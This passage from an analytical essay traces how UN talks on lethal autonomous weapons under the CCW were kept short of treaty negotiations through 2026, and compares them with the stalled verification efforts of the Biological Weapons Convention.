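China has avoided taking a firm position on a treaty. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it among forty countries calling for new law on autonomous weapons, with the qualification "on use only". Such a law would restrict the use of the weapons in war but let China develop, produce and stockpile them. The three original CCW protocols also regulate only use. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* later placed China among the prominent countries that opposed a treaty or were undecided.

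In October 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. The abstention could mean that China is undecided, or that it opposes a binding treaty and is content to let others take the blame for stopping it.

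Other governments may be in a similar position. Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). That is more than twice the five that voted against the resolution. The Arms Control Association's list of opposed or undecided states also included Japan and the United Kingdom, which had joined the American draft articles. Votes in New York are an unreliable guide because General Assembly resolutions are not binding. A government can support negotiations there and still object to a mandate in Geneva, where its objection would stop the negotiations.

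## How autonomous weapons talks were kept short of negotiation

BWC members agreed in 1994 to negotiate a binding instrument, and they had a full draft when the United States rejected it. CCW members have repeatedly renewed their talks on autonomous weapons since 2014, but they have never agreed on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Much of the dispute has therefore been about single words: whether governments should "consider", "formulate", "elaborate" or "negotiate", and whether the result should be "elements", an "instrument" or a "protocol".

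The wording of a mandate matters because it limits what a chair can put to the group. If members have agreed only to exchange views, a delegation that dislikes a draft rule can object that the group has no authority to draft rules, without having to argue against the rule's contents. Blocking a mandate is also less embarrassing than blocking a finished text, because nobody can point to a particular protection for civilians that the government refused.

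### From informal meetings to "elements"

CCW members first took up autonomous weapons at informal expert meetings in Geneva, held each spring from 2014 to 2016. Diplomats, military officers, lawyers and engineers gave presentations, and the chair summarized the discussion in a report under his own name. No government had to endorse the report, so states that opposed new rules could attend without conceding anything.

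The review conference of December 2016 created the Group of Governmental Experts to explore options and agree on possible recommendations. The group could adopt conclusions on behalf of all members. Members had to cancel its first session, planned for August 2017, because too many governments had not paid their contributions, and the group first met that November.

The group's best-known product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which CCW members endorsed in 2019. They include that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Other principles suited states that were wary of regulation. One is that peaceful uses of the technology should not be hampered. Another is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, which gave governments that wanted to keep the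 talks there agreed text to cite. None of the principles requires a particular degree of human control, so a government could endorse the whole list without changing any weapon it had or planned.

At the next review conference, in December 2021, forty countries were calling for new law. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, and Portugal suggested compiling a "compendium" of how existing law applies. Neither idea got much support. Human Rights Watch reports that members settled on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" over ten days in 2022, if there was enough money. This wording covered both draft protocols from supporters of a treaty and a voluntary code of conduct. Members renewed the mandate for 2023 with little change.

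The 2023 mandate was the first to mention an instrument. The group was to formulate a set of elements for one, "without prejudging its nature", and could also work on other measures. The group was to finish preferably before the end of 2025, according to the United Nations report of the members' 2025 meeting, but it used the full three years, until the next review conference.

| Period | Task | What it allowed | What it excluded or left open |
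|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Discuss questions about the technology, informally | Presentations and a chair's report | Agreed findings on the weapons |
| 2017–2019 | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations | Joint conclusions, such as the guiding principles | Work on the text of any rules |
| 2020–2021 | Use the principles to clarify and develop a "normative and operational framework" | Recommendations about that framework | Any commitment that it would be law |
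| 2022–2023 | "Consider proposals" and elaborate possible measures | Debate on draft protocols and voluntary measures alike | A choice between them |
| 2024–2026 | Formulate elements of an instrument | A common text | Negotiating a treaty, and the instrument's legal nature |
| 2027–2028 | "Elaborate" an instrument | A full text and advice on its legal nature | Any commitment to a protocol or to prohibitions |

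The task has become more definite as members went from discussing questions to drafting elements and then an instrument. But this progress took twelve years, and the opponents of a treaty never had to accept that one would follow.

### How the experts' text lost its technical tests

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of comments. The group spent thirty days of formal meetings on it, and he also held many informal consultations.

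Support for turning this text into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, counted more than 70 by the end of the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 CCW members. Those 70 made up 55% of the membership, and exceeded the 65 needed to call a special conference under Article 8. But the group had to adopt its report by consensus, so one objection could still keep any sentence out.

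The group could reach consensus only by removing whatever someone objected to. In March the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations called too weak to protect civilians. Belgium warned the group not to delete paragraph after paragraph in a "consensus spree". Participants in an earlier consultation had already complained that previously agreed technical requirements on predictability, traceability and reliability were missing from the draft, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

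One deletion at the final session shows how the open-ended mandate itself made some rules impossible to write. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records In den Bosch presenting a revised draft on 3 September without a paragraph that had already gone through many versions. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", because treaties use it to create duties and this was not a treaty. But "should" might have suggested that states' existing duties were optional. So he removed the paragraph and said it might return in future negotiations. Austria regretted the loss and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

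France and Portugal urged flexibility, arguing that because the group's mandate did not extend to negotiating a treaty, delegations could live with less than ideal wording. South Korea said the group had reached its destination. Switzerland called the draft a "possible landing zone" but also the minimum it needed, and warned against further deletions. Brazil agreed that diluting the text further would be untenable.

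Late changes diluted the text further. The chair moved the most disputed paragraphs, on the role of humans, to an informal evening session, and talks ran past the meeting's scheduled end on Friday 4 September. The group adopted its report early on 5 September. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Armenia, for instance, had welcomed safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, but Human Rights Watch found no reference to reliability in the final version.

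The adopted text still has some substance. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes the session where In den Bosch summarised it for the committee preparing the review conference. The text contains an agreed characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies to them and sets out related prohibitions and regulations. It makes human judgement and control a requirement for complying with the law, despite the American objection in March. It also lists measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability.

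Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes that removed all references to the design and development of the weapons. The text still contains measures for different stages of a weapon's life, so some duties before use may remain, but a state could more easily argue that the elements concern only use. The group narrowed the legal basis from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law. It also cut the reference to ethical considerations, which matter most to those who think a machine should not choose to kill a person even when the killing would be lawful.

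The loss of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability may matter more in practice, because engineers can test these properties. A weapon is predictable if its user can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it does so consistently. It is explainable if someone can work out why it selected a target, and traceable if investigators can reconstruct the attack from its records. The text instead requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects, which is a sensible aim but a much looser standard. A manufacturer could claim to meet it with a training manual, whereas a traceability rule would require the weapon to keep records.

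Russia had insisted that states settle what they were talking about before they discussed prohibitions. The characterisation in the September text went a long way towards meeting that condition, and Russia welcomed the consensus, but it did not become any readier to negotiate. Russia could reply that a characterisation adopted "without prejudice" to later discussions is not a definition. Still, its behaviour suggests that the lack of a definition was not its main reason for refusing to negotiate.

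### The dispute over the next mandate

The experts recommended that the review conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. A few days later, governments disagreed about this in the preparatory committee. Russia wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". Austria replied that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues" and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The United Kingdom wanted a way forward with broad support that preserved the consensus, and China called for a mutually acceptable mandate, but neither said whether the group should negotiate a treaty.

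In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on new protocols, proposed a slower schedule in his draft of 23 October. It provided for 15 negotiating days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By November, the United States had made clear that it wanted five years and a non-binding result.

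Schialer's version gave opponents an extra year but kept the two words they objected to most, "negotiate" and "protocol". Stop Killer Robots urged governments to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

### Obstruction through the agenda

Before members could discuss any of these drafts, they had to agree on an agenda, which had become difficult in recent years. Russia's objections to observers had pushed the November 2024 meeting into informal mode. In September 2025, three regional groups reported that they could not find anyone to chair that year's meeting. The non-aligned group eventually nominated Uganda's deputy ambassador, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero, on the understanding that the planned three-day meeting would last one day and have no general debate. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* recorded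 that the meeting lasted 31 minutes. Participants submitted nineteen working papers but discussed none of them at the meeting.

The official record does not explain why no one wanted the job, so it would be unfair to call the 2025 meeting deliberate obstruction. A thankless task and a shortage of money would be enough to explain it. But members lost their last annual debate before the review conference, and those who wanted less discussion of a treaty got it without having to act.

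In November 2026, Russia openly obstructed the members' yearly meetings on two existing protocols, which cover explosive remnants of war and mines. At the meetings, held on 12 and 13 November, Russia would accept the agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any member complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would have to stop. Both meetings ended without an agenda, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.

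The conditions were aimed mainly at the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and often uses its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. But they would have affected the other observers too. If the EU spoke first and mentioned Ukraine, Russia could have ended the session before the Red Cross spoke. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers said, and Germany argued that it would take powers away from the conference president. The United States also objected, although it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

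Russia made the same objection when the review conference opened on Monday 16 November. The president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, suspended the public proceedings before noon and began informal consultations. Six hours later he was still trying to resolve what he called a "procedural impasse", and he announced that the closed-door talks would continue the next day. The Straits Times reported that Russia's representative promised him "full, positive and constructive support".

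CCW members had no accepted way to outvote Russia, even on the order of speakers. BWC conference rules allow a majority vote on procedural questions, which could have settled the matter in minutes. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible".

The members met behind closed doors for much of the week and held only a handful of public sessions. Observers were therefore absent from most of the discussions, which gave Russia much of what it had wanted even though no one had agreed to its conditions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that procedural disagreements had kept the conference from reviewing how members were applying the existing protocols, at a time of rising civilian casualties.

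### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, gives the fullest account of the closed talks. He clearly supports that goal, but news agencies confirm several of his main points. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The wording then weakened in stages.

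| Time | Wording in the draft mandate |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
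| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday, delegations had also weakened the description of a protocol, which would now mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". That day Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft final report, including to parts unrelated to the central dispute, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). Each request used up time, which hurt supporters of a treaty more than it hurt Russia, because there would be no negotiations if the conference ended without a decision.

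The "framework protocol" was an odd idea, because the CCW is already a framework treaty and its protocols are supposed to contain the actual rules. Nobody seemed sure what it meant. The next proposal, a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, resembled an approach France had been promoting. It at least offered something to both camps, but it didn't satisfy Russia either.

The conference was due to end on Friday evening. Delegates had to leave the main hall, where technicians were preparing the opening ceremony of the world chess championship, and squeezed into a smaller room upstairs. Before midnight, many of them huddled around Russia's representative, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a copy of an Agence France-Presse report. Later, fifteen delegates held whispered talks on a staircase.

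At about two in the morning, the majority gave up its demand for a protocol. The draft now referred only to an instrument, which left open whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, both phrases had been removed from the draft.

Delegates heard that Moscow had not authorized the head of the Russian delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. If so, the other side could not persuade him and could only offer more concessions or leave without a deal. Political scientists call this a two-level game, because a diplomat bargains with foreign governments and with his own at the same time. A negotiator whose government limits what he can accept can often get better terms than one who is free to compromise. He also has a reason to exaggerate those limits, and no one in Geneva could check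 with Moscow at two in the morning. The story comes from corridor talk, so it is better evidence of why the other side made concessions than of what Russia would finally have accepted.

### How many states were refusing

A diplomat told Agence France-Presse that the conference was close to consensus on the need to negotiate something and that only one delegation was actively opposing it. But the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested that other countries were behind Russia, saying, "Nobody's innocent." According to Yeni Şafak, which relied on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, Thöni told reporters that "some delegations" had objected to the word "negotiate".

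These accounts are compatible if several states disliked the mandate and one was willing to keep objecting until the end. The United States had been asking for a non-binding instrument and had helped to weaken the text on Thursday. It is not known whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft, which promised negotiations but not a treaty, because Russia's objection meant that it did not have to take a position.

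### How much the verb changed

A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty if members have agreed that they want one. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that convention in 2024. The CCW mandate, by contrast, names only an instrument, and it lost the reference to prohibitions and restrictions that would have indicated the instrument's contents.

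The two nouns therefore matter more than the verb. If members had agreed to "elaborate a protocol", supporters could have treated the replacement of "negotiate" as a courtesy to Moscow. But a code of conduct would also fulfil the mandate they adopted.

The mandate compares more favourably with earlier ones. The 2021 mandate already used "elaborate", but its object was "possible measures". In 2023 the object became elements of an instrument, and now it is the instrument itself. The expert group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. A chair who wants to put treaty language on the screen in 2027 will have better grounds than In den Bosch had when he deleted the paragraph containing "shall". Opponents can answer that the mandate leaves the instrument's legal nature open and that "shall" would prejudge it.

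### Achievement or missed opportunity

Thöni and Nakamitsu both called the outcome a "significant achievement". Thöni stressed that members had agreed to start work on an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion, and said it would clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. Nakamitsu conceded that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. "The path to or possibility to have a legally binding ..." she said, Anews reported.

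The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and called this a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that members were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times). Løvold thought that states serious about the problem would now have to address it elsewhere.

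The officials and the campaigners broadly agree on what happened but compare it with different alternatives. Thöni had spent Monday unable to open the conference, so any mandate was a success by comparison. The campaigners compared the result with the protocol that a majority had backed a few days earlier. Both sides also had reasons to present the result as they did, since a conference president and a UN official want the forum to look useful, and a campaign needs its supporters to stay angry.

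The campaigners have the better case on the narrower question of binding obligations, because the conference neither added any nor committed anyone to adding them. Nakamitsu is right that the path remains open, but any member has been able to propose a protocol under Article 8 since the treaty took effect. The supporters still lack a commitment from the reluctant states to negotiate one.

### Why members keep renewing the talks

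CCW members have agreed on one mandate after another for the expert group but not on a single binding rule for autonomous weapons, although both decisions require consensus. They keep agreeing on mandates because the group's work would otherwise stop, and hardly anyone in the CCW wants that. By contrast, if they fail to agree on a new protocol, the existing law continues.

In the model of ideal points, mandates can be placed on a scale from 0 (no more talks) through 2 (discussion), 3 (elaborating an instrument) and 4 (negotiating an instrument) to 5 (negotiating a protocol). A reluctant state most prefers 2. Because the old mandate has expired, failure to agree means 0. That is two steps from the reluctant state's ideal, so it will accept only a mandate strictly between 0 and 4. The supporters most prefer 5 and will accept anything above 0, so a mandate at 3 can pass but one at 4 cannot.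 The numbers are invented, but the order of the options matches the concessions of that Friday night.

Even the reluctant states would lose something if the talks ended. Russia told the preparatory committee that the CCW was the best possible platform and that taking the subject to other forums would be counterproductive. As long as the expert group exists, governments that want a treaty have a reason to wait for it, and Russia keeps its veto over the result, so it gives up little by accepting two more years of meetings.

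Any of the 70 members that wanted negotiations could also have vetoed the 3:30 text, as Stop Killer Robots had urged, but none did. Meyer had explained why to journalists earlier that night, saying, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," because that would be terrible for the world and for the United Nations. A government that has spent three years on a text does not want it to lapse, and it would have to explain to its own public why it had stopped the talks it had called for. Russia knew this, so a threat to walk out would have had little effect unless the supporters had another forum for negotiations.

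Renewing the talks is also convenient for the governments in between. A state that speaks in favour of a treaty but has doubts about it can vote for another round without revealing them. Officials can report progress, and diplomats can go home with a document. The harm falls mainly on people who take no part in the talks, and it grows slowly enough that no single renewal appears to have caused it.

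When the group finishes in 2028, members will have to decide by consensus whether its instrument should be binding, a question they removed from the draft in the early hours of 21 November. Any one member will again be able to block a decision.

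## What changed while the terms stood still

BWC members have the same binding obligations as in 1975, and CCW members still have no rule written for autonomous weapons. BWC members have added reports, meetings and shared interpretations, but none of these creates a legal duty. During the same decades, the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme, and armies began using weapons that may be able to find their own targets.

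### Annual declarations

In 1986 BWC members agreed to exchange information every year about their biological activities, through reports known as confidence-building measures. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a 2025 background paper by the support unit that handles the reports, describes their history. The reports first covered four areas, which members expanded to eight in 1991 and revised again in 2011. A government now reports by 15 April each year on its laboratories and biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks, publication of results, relevant laws, past weapons or defence programmes, and vaccine plants.

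Participation has grown slowly. Fewer than a hundred members reported in every year before 2023. CBW Events (2025) gives totals of 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the membership. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had reported for that year.

A high reporting rate would not make the reports reliable. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, point to a lack of analysis, restricted access to many of the reports, and doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. The public can read a report on the United Nations' *CBM Report Submissions* page only if the government that wrote it agrees.

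Suppose a government leaves a large fermentation plant off its form. The form will look complete to any member that doesn't know about the plant. A member that does know can ask about it or call a consultative meeting under Article V, but it has no right to a written answer or a visit, rights it might have had under the 2001 draft protocol.

Figures for the Middle East show how little regular reporting reveals about compliance. Thirteen of the region's nineteen members, including Iran, Iraq and Libya, had reported in at least three of the past five years. But only Qatar and Saudi Arabia submitted reports on their own compliance at the 2022 review conference. A government with other sources can still use the declarations by comparing them with what it knows.

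### Interpretations, a small office and annual meetings

Review conferences have also recorded how members understand the treaty. Article I does not mention using biological weapons, but at the Fourth Review Conference in 1996 members declared that the ban effectively covers use. This made it harder for a government to argue that it could lawfully use a weapon it was not allowed to possess. In this declaration, as in the later one on synthetic agents, members interpreted an existing duty rather than creating a new one.

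These texts can also be ambiguous. In 2011 members encouraged one another to report on technology cooperation "at least biannually", and they repeated the word in 2016. In English it can mean twice a year or every two years. Delegates resolved the ambiguity only in August 2026, when they compared the versions in the six official languages and found that the wording in the other five meant every two years.

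Members created the Implementation Support Unit in 2006 with three staff and added a fourth post in 2022. The unit organises meetings, collects the declarations, encourages more states to join and runs a database of offers and requests for assistance. Its tasks do not include judging whether a declaration is true. Members pay for the unit and have had to renew its mandate at each review conference since 2006.

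The annual meetings that began with the 2002 compromise have continued in various formats. Officials and scientists use them to compare national laws or discuss disease outbreaks, but members have had trouble changing even voluntary measures. In 2012 and 2013, members discussed how to increase participation in the declarations, and between 2018 and 2020 they returned to the quantity and quality of reports. According to a United Nations transcript, the declaration forms have not changed since 2011.

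A single state can also stop a meeting from discussing anything of substance. In December 2025 Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting, so members cut the meeting from three days to one and dealt only with procedure. CBW Events (2025) counted about a dozen delegations that spoke, none of which explicitly supported Russia.

### The Working Group's draft

In 2022 members set up the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, the first body since 2001 with authority to consider legally binding measures. It covers seven topics: technology cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for a state under biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and funding.

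The draft report would create a body to advise members on science and technology and another, with a steering group and a trust fund, to promote cooperation under Article X. Delegations have rearranged paragraphs so that the sections on the two bodies mirror each other, because some governments insist on equal treatment for both. The 1994 mandate for the protocol talks combined inspections and technology cooperation for a similar reason.

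The draft also provides for another working group on compliance and verification, open to all members. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports a clear consensus in February that the next review conference should establish it. But delegations disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted to limit verification to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Others wanted to include more of the treaty, and some wanted to verify whether members were sharing technology under Article X. Delegations also argued over whether to keep the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which members had already accepted in 2022.

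The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, began with delegations reopening paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. On the first afternoon, Meyer told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. The pace then improved, and members finished the section on confidence-building measures and settled almost all the remaining points on what the verification group might discuss. They also agreed that the scientific body would report to them every year.

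At the end of the session, the support unit calculated that members had agreed, formally or provisionally, on 93.5% of the text. This figure overstates how close they are to agreement, because even the formally agreed paragraphs depend on members accepting the whole report, and the rest includes some of the BWC's oldest disputes, such as the one over export controls.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. The United States also caused difficulties. It was the only delegation in the plenary debate to oppose trust fund contributions from outside the membership, such as from the European Union, and the only one to refuse a compromise on the geographical and gender balance of the scientific experts. When Iran and the United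 States both asked for more time on the same proposal, Meyer remarked that the meetings were funny because the two countries could agree.

Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 review conference, warned on the last day that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Members then hold their annual meeting, which will set the dates for the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. The group can only make recommendations to that conference. Meyer has suggested finding ways for the conference to put some recommendations into effect immediately, because members might otherwise have to wait for the following conference in 2032.

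If the 2027 conference adopts everything in the draft, members will gain two useful bodies and another forum for discussing verification, but no new legal duty to declare laboratories or admit inspectors. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that new bodies will matter only if members give them enough money, expertise and political support.

### The American proposal for AI verification

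For a short time it seemed that the United States might help end the deadlock. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was surprising because the United States had rejected the protocol in 2001. Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, endorsed the idea immediately. A month later the United States (2025) repeated it in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, again without explaining how such a system would work.

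*A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical article in The Trench by a longtime observer of BWC meetings, gives the fullest account of what followed. The American delegation held a lunchtime event at the December 2025 session of the Working Group but submitted no working paper. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification measures at the end of his speech but did not connect them to AI. The speakers avoided a campaigner's questions about how anyone would test such a system or keep confidence in it.

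By August 2026 the proposal had not produced a visible negotiating plan. CBW Events' daily reports from the ninth session describe the United States asking about the phrase "legally-binding" but mention no American paper on an AI system.

Some of DiNanno's ideas could be useful. Software could compare declarations with scientific papers or equipment purchases and find gaps that four staff members would miss. But someone would still need the right to ask a government about a gap and to visit the site if the answer was poor. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, saw the renewed attention to verification as an opportunity to modernise the treaty. To take that opportunity, members would have to settle the questions about access that divided them in 2001.

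### The Soviet programme

The most serious known violation of the BWC began almost as soon as the treaty existed. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology enterprise and did some civilian work. Biopreparat was part of a larger weapons programme that also included military laboratories such as one in Sverdlovsk. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe the programme in detail in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and prepared to make anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons in large quantities.

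Alibek's figures rest partly on his memory, but others have confirmed that the programme existed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme there, and Yeltsin acknowledged offensive work in 1992. Outsiders needed years to confirm even one accident. Matthew Meselson and colleagues could not study the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on site until 1992, and in 1994 they showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility.

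This history also provides some evidence about inspections. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, one of the British inspectors, later recounted that their hosts kept them out of some rooms. The visitors still saw enough, including equipment for testing aerosols, to conclude that the work was offensive. But they knew where to look because of Pasechnik, so their success is better evidence about visits to investigate a particular suspicion than about the random visits in the 2001 draft.

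Later that year a Soviet team toured sites in the United States. Alibek wrote that he had believed in a secret American weapons programme until this trip, when he found no sign of one. If other Soviet officials had shared that belief, the lack of inspections may have helped sustain the Soviet programme as well as hide it. One official's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that inspections can also reassure states about their rivals, a benefit that people tend to miss when they debate how to catch cheats.

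In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Experts went to several civilian facilities over the next two years, but the arrangement broke down before any of them saw the Russian military laboratories.

### Accusations without a referee

The BWC has no body that can decide whether a member is violating it, so official findings come from governments with their own interests. In its 2024 compliance report, the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes and raised concerns about activities in China and Iran. Russia denies the charge and has made its own accusations against the United States, including in a 2022 complaint to the Security Council. Outside experts doubted that complaint, and the American assessments deserve more weight, but those assessments rely largely on intelligence that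 other governments cannot check.

An American speech in October 2025 shows the difference an inspectorate can make. The United States said that some countries were pursuing biological weapons but did not name them. It did name Iran, Sudan and Russia when it made accusations about chemical weapons. It could also cite three reports by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, that had found riot control agents in munitions Ukrainian forces recovered from the front. Governments may also withhold names for diplomatic reasons, but the United States had no such reports to cite on biological weapons.

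### Autonomous weapons in battle

The best-known report of autonomous weapons in combat comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN Security Council panel of experts reported on fighting in 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The weapons the panel named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that explodes when it hits its target. The panel wrote that such weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability and could attack without a data link to an operator.

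The UN panel described what Kargu-2 drones could do and said that forces had used them in Libya. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target without an operator in any particular attack, or that such an attack had killed anyone. Many news stories nevertheless treated the episode as the first case of a machine hunting people by itself. The manufacturer said that an operator selects the target. The drones were probably in Libya, but it is uncertain whether anyone used them autonomously.

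Reports from Ukraine have a similar gap. Both armies use drones that an operator steers towards a target and that can then follow it without further commands if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has picked the target, these drones fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had also attacked targets without an operator, on a small scale. That claim is more direct than the UN panel's about Libya, but it came from a company with a product to sell.

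Physical evidence may not show whether a soldier or a drone's software chose the target, because the wreckage can look the same either way. The answer may exist only in records that the army or manufacturer controls. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. The traceability requirement was aimed at this problem, but governments removed it from the CCW experts' text earlier that year.

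How certain it is that autonomous weapons have been used also depends on the definition. They have undoubtedly been used under the broad American definition, which includes ship defence systems. The evidence is much weaker for machines that select human targets, which worry campaigners most.

### Restraint, cover or little effect

There are three main views of how a treaty affects governments' conduct if its terms never change. The first is that even an old ban restrains governments by stigmatizing the weapon. The second is that it gives cover to violators, or to governments whose work stays just outside the ban. The third is that governments build or reject weapons mainly for military reasons and would have acted much the same without the treaty.

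The case for stigma is strongest in biology. CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. The secrecy of the Soviet programme supports this view to some extent. A government that hides a weapon cannot openly threaten anyone with it, and must hide it from many of its own officials too. No government today defends having biological weapons. But their rarity could have other causes as well. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the BWC existed, and the Geneva Protocol had banned use since 1925. Biological weapons also act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the side that uses them.

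Supporters of the cover argument can cite the same Soviet programme, since the government running it had publicly promised not to have one. But the BWC had no inspectors, so joining did not spare the Soviet Union any inspections it would have faced as a non-member. Membership did not prevent suspicion either, as the United States publicly asked about Sverdlovsk in 1980. It provided cover only if signing made other governments trust the Soviet Union more. That may have happened in the 1970s, but proving it would take evidence of what those governments would have believed if the Soviet Union had not signed.

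Conduct just outside a ban is easier to find than clear violations. The American government considered its secret biological projects, reported in 2001, lawful because it regarded them as defensive. An army using autonomous weapons can keep one human step, such as approving a target for a drone to follow, and say that a person remains in charge. That step may be a real safeguard or a formality, depending on how much time and information the person has.

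The evidence so far best fits the view that the forum has had little effect on autonomous weapons. Governments kept developing them throughout the talks, and the ICRC warned in November 2026 that the risks had grown during the year. A government can cite the talks when critics ask what it is doing about the problem, but there is little sign that this has sped up development. Many armies still keep an operator involved, but this may be because the software makes mistakes or commanders want control, rather than because of the Geneva talks.

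Better evidence could separate the three views.

| View | What internal government records would contain | What a comparison of states would find |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma restrains | Decisions to reject a useful weapon because of the ban | States abandon or avoid programmes after joining, while similar non-members keep theirs |
| The treaty gives cover | Plans to use membership or talks to deflect questions | Members attract less suspicion than non-members doing similar work |
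| Little effect | Decisions based only on military value and cost | Joining makes no difference |

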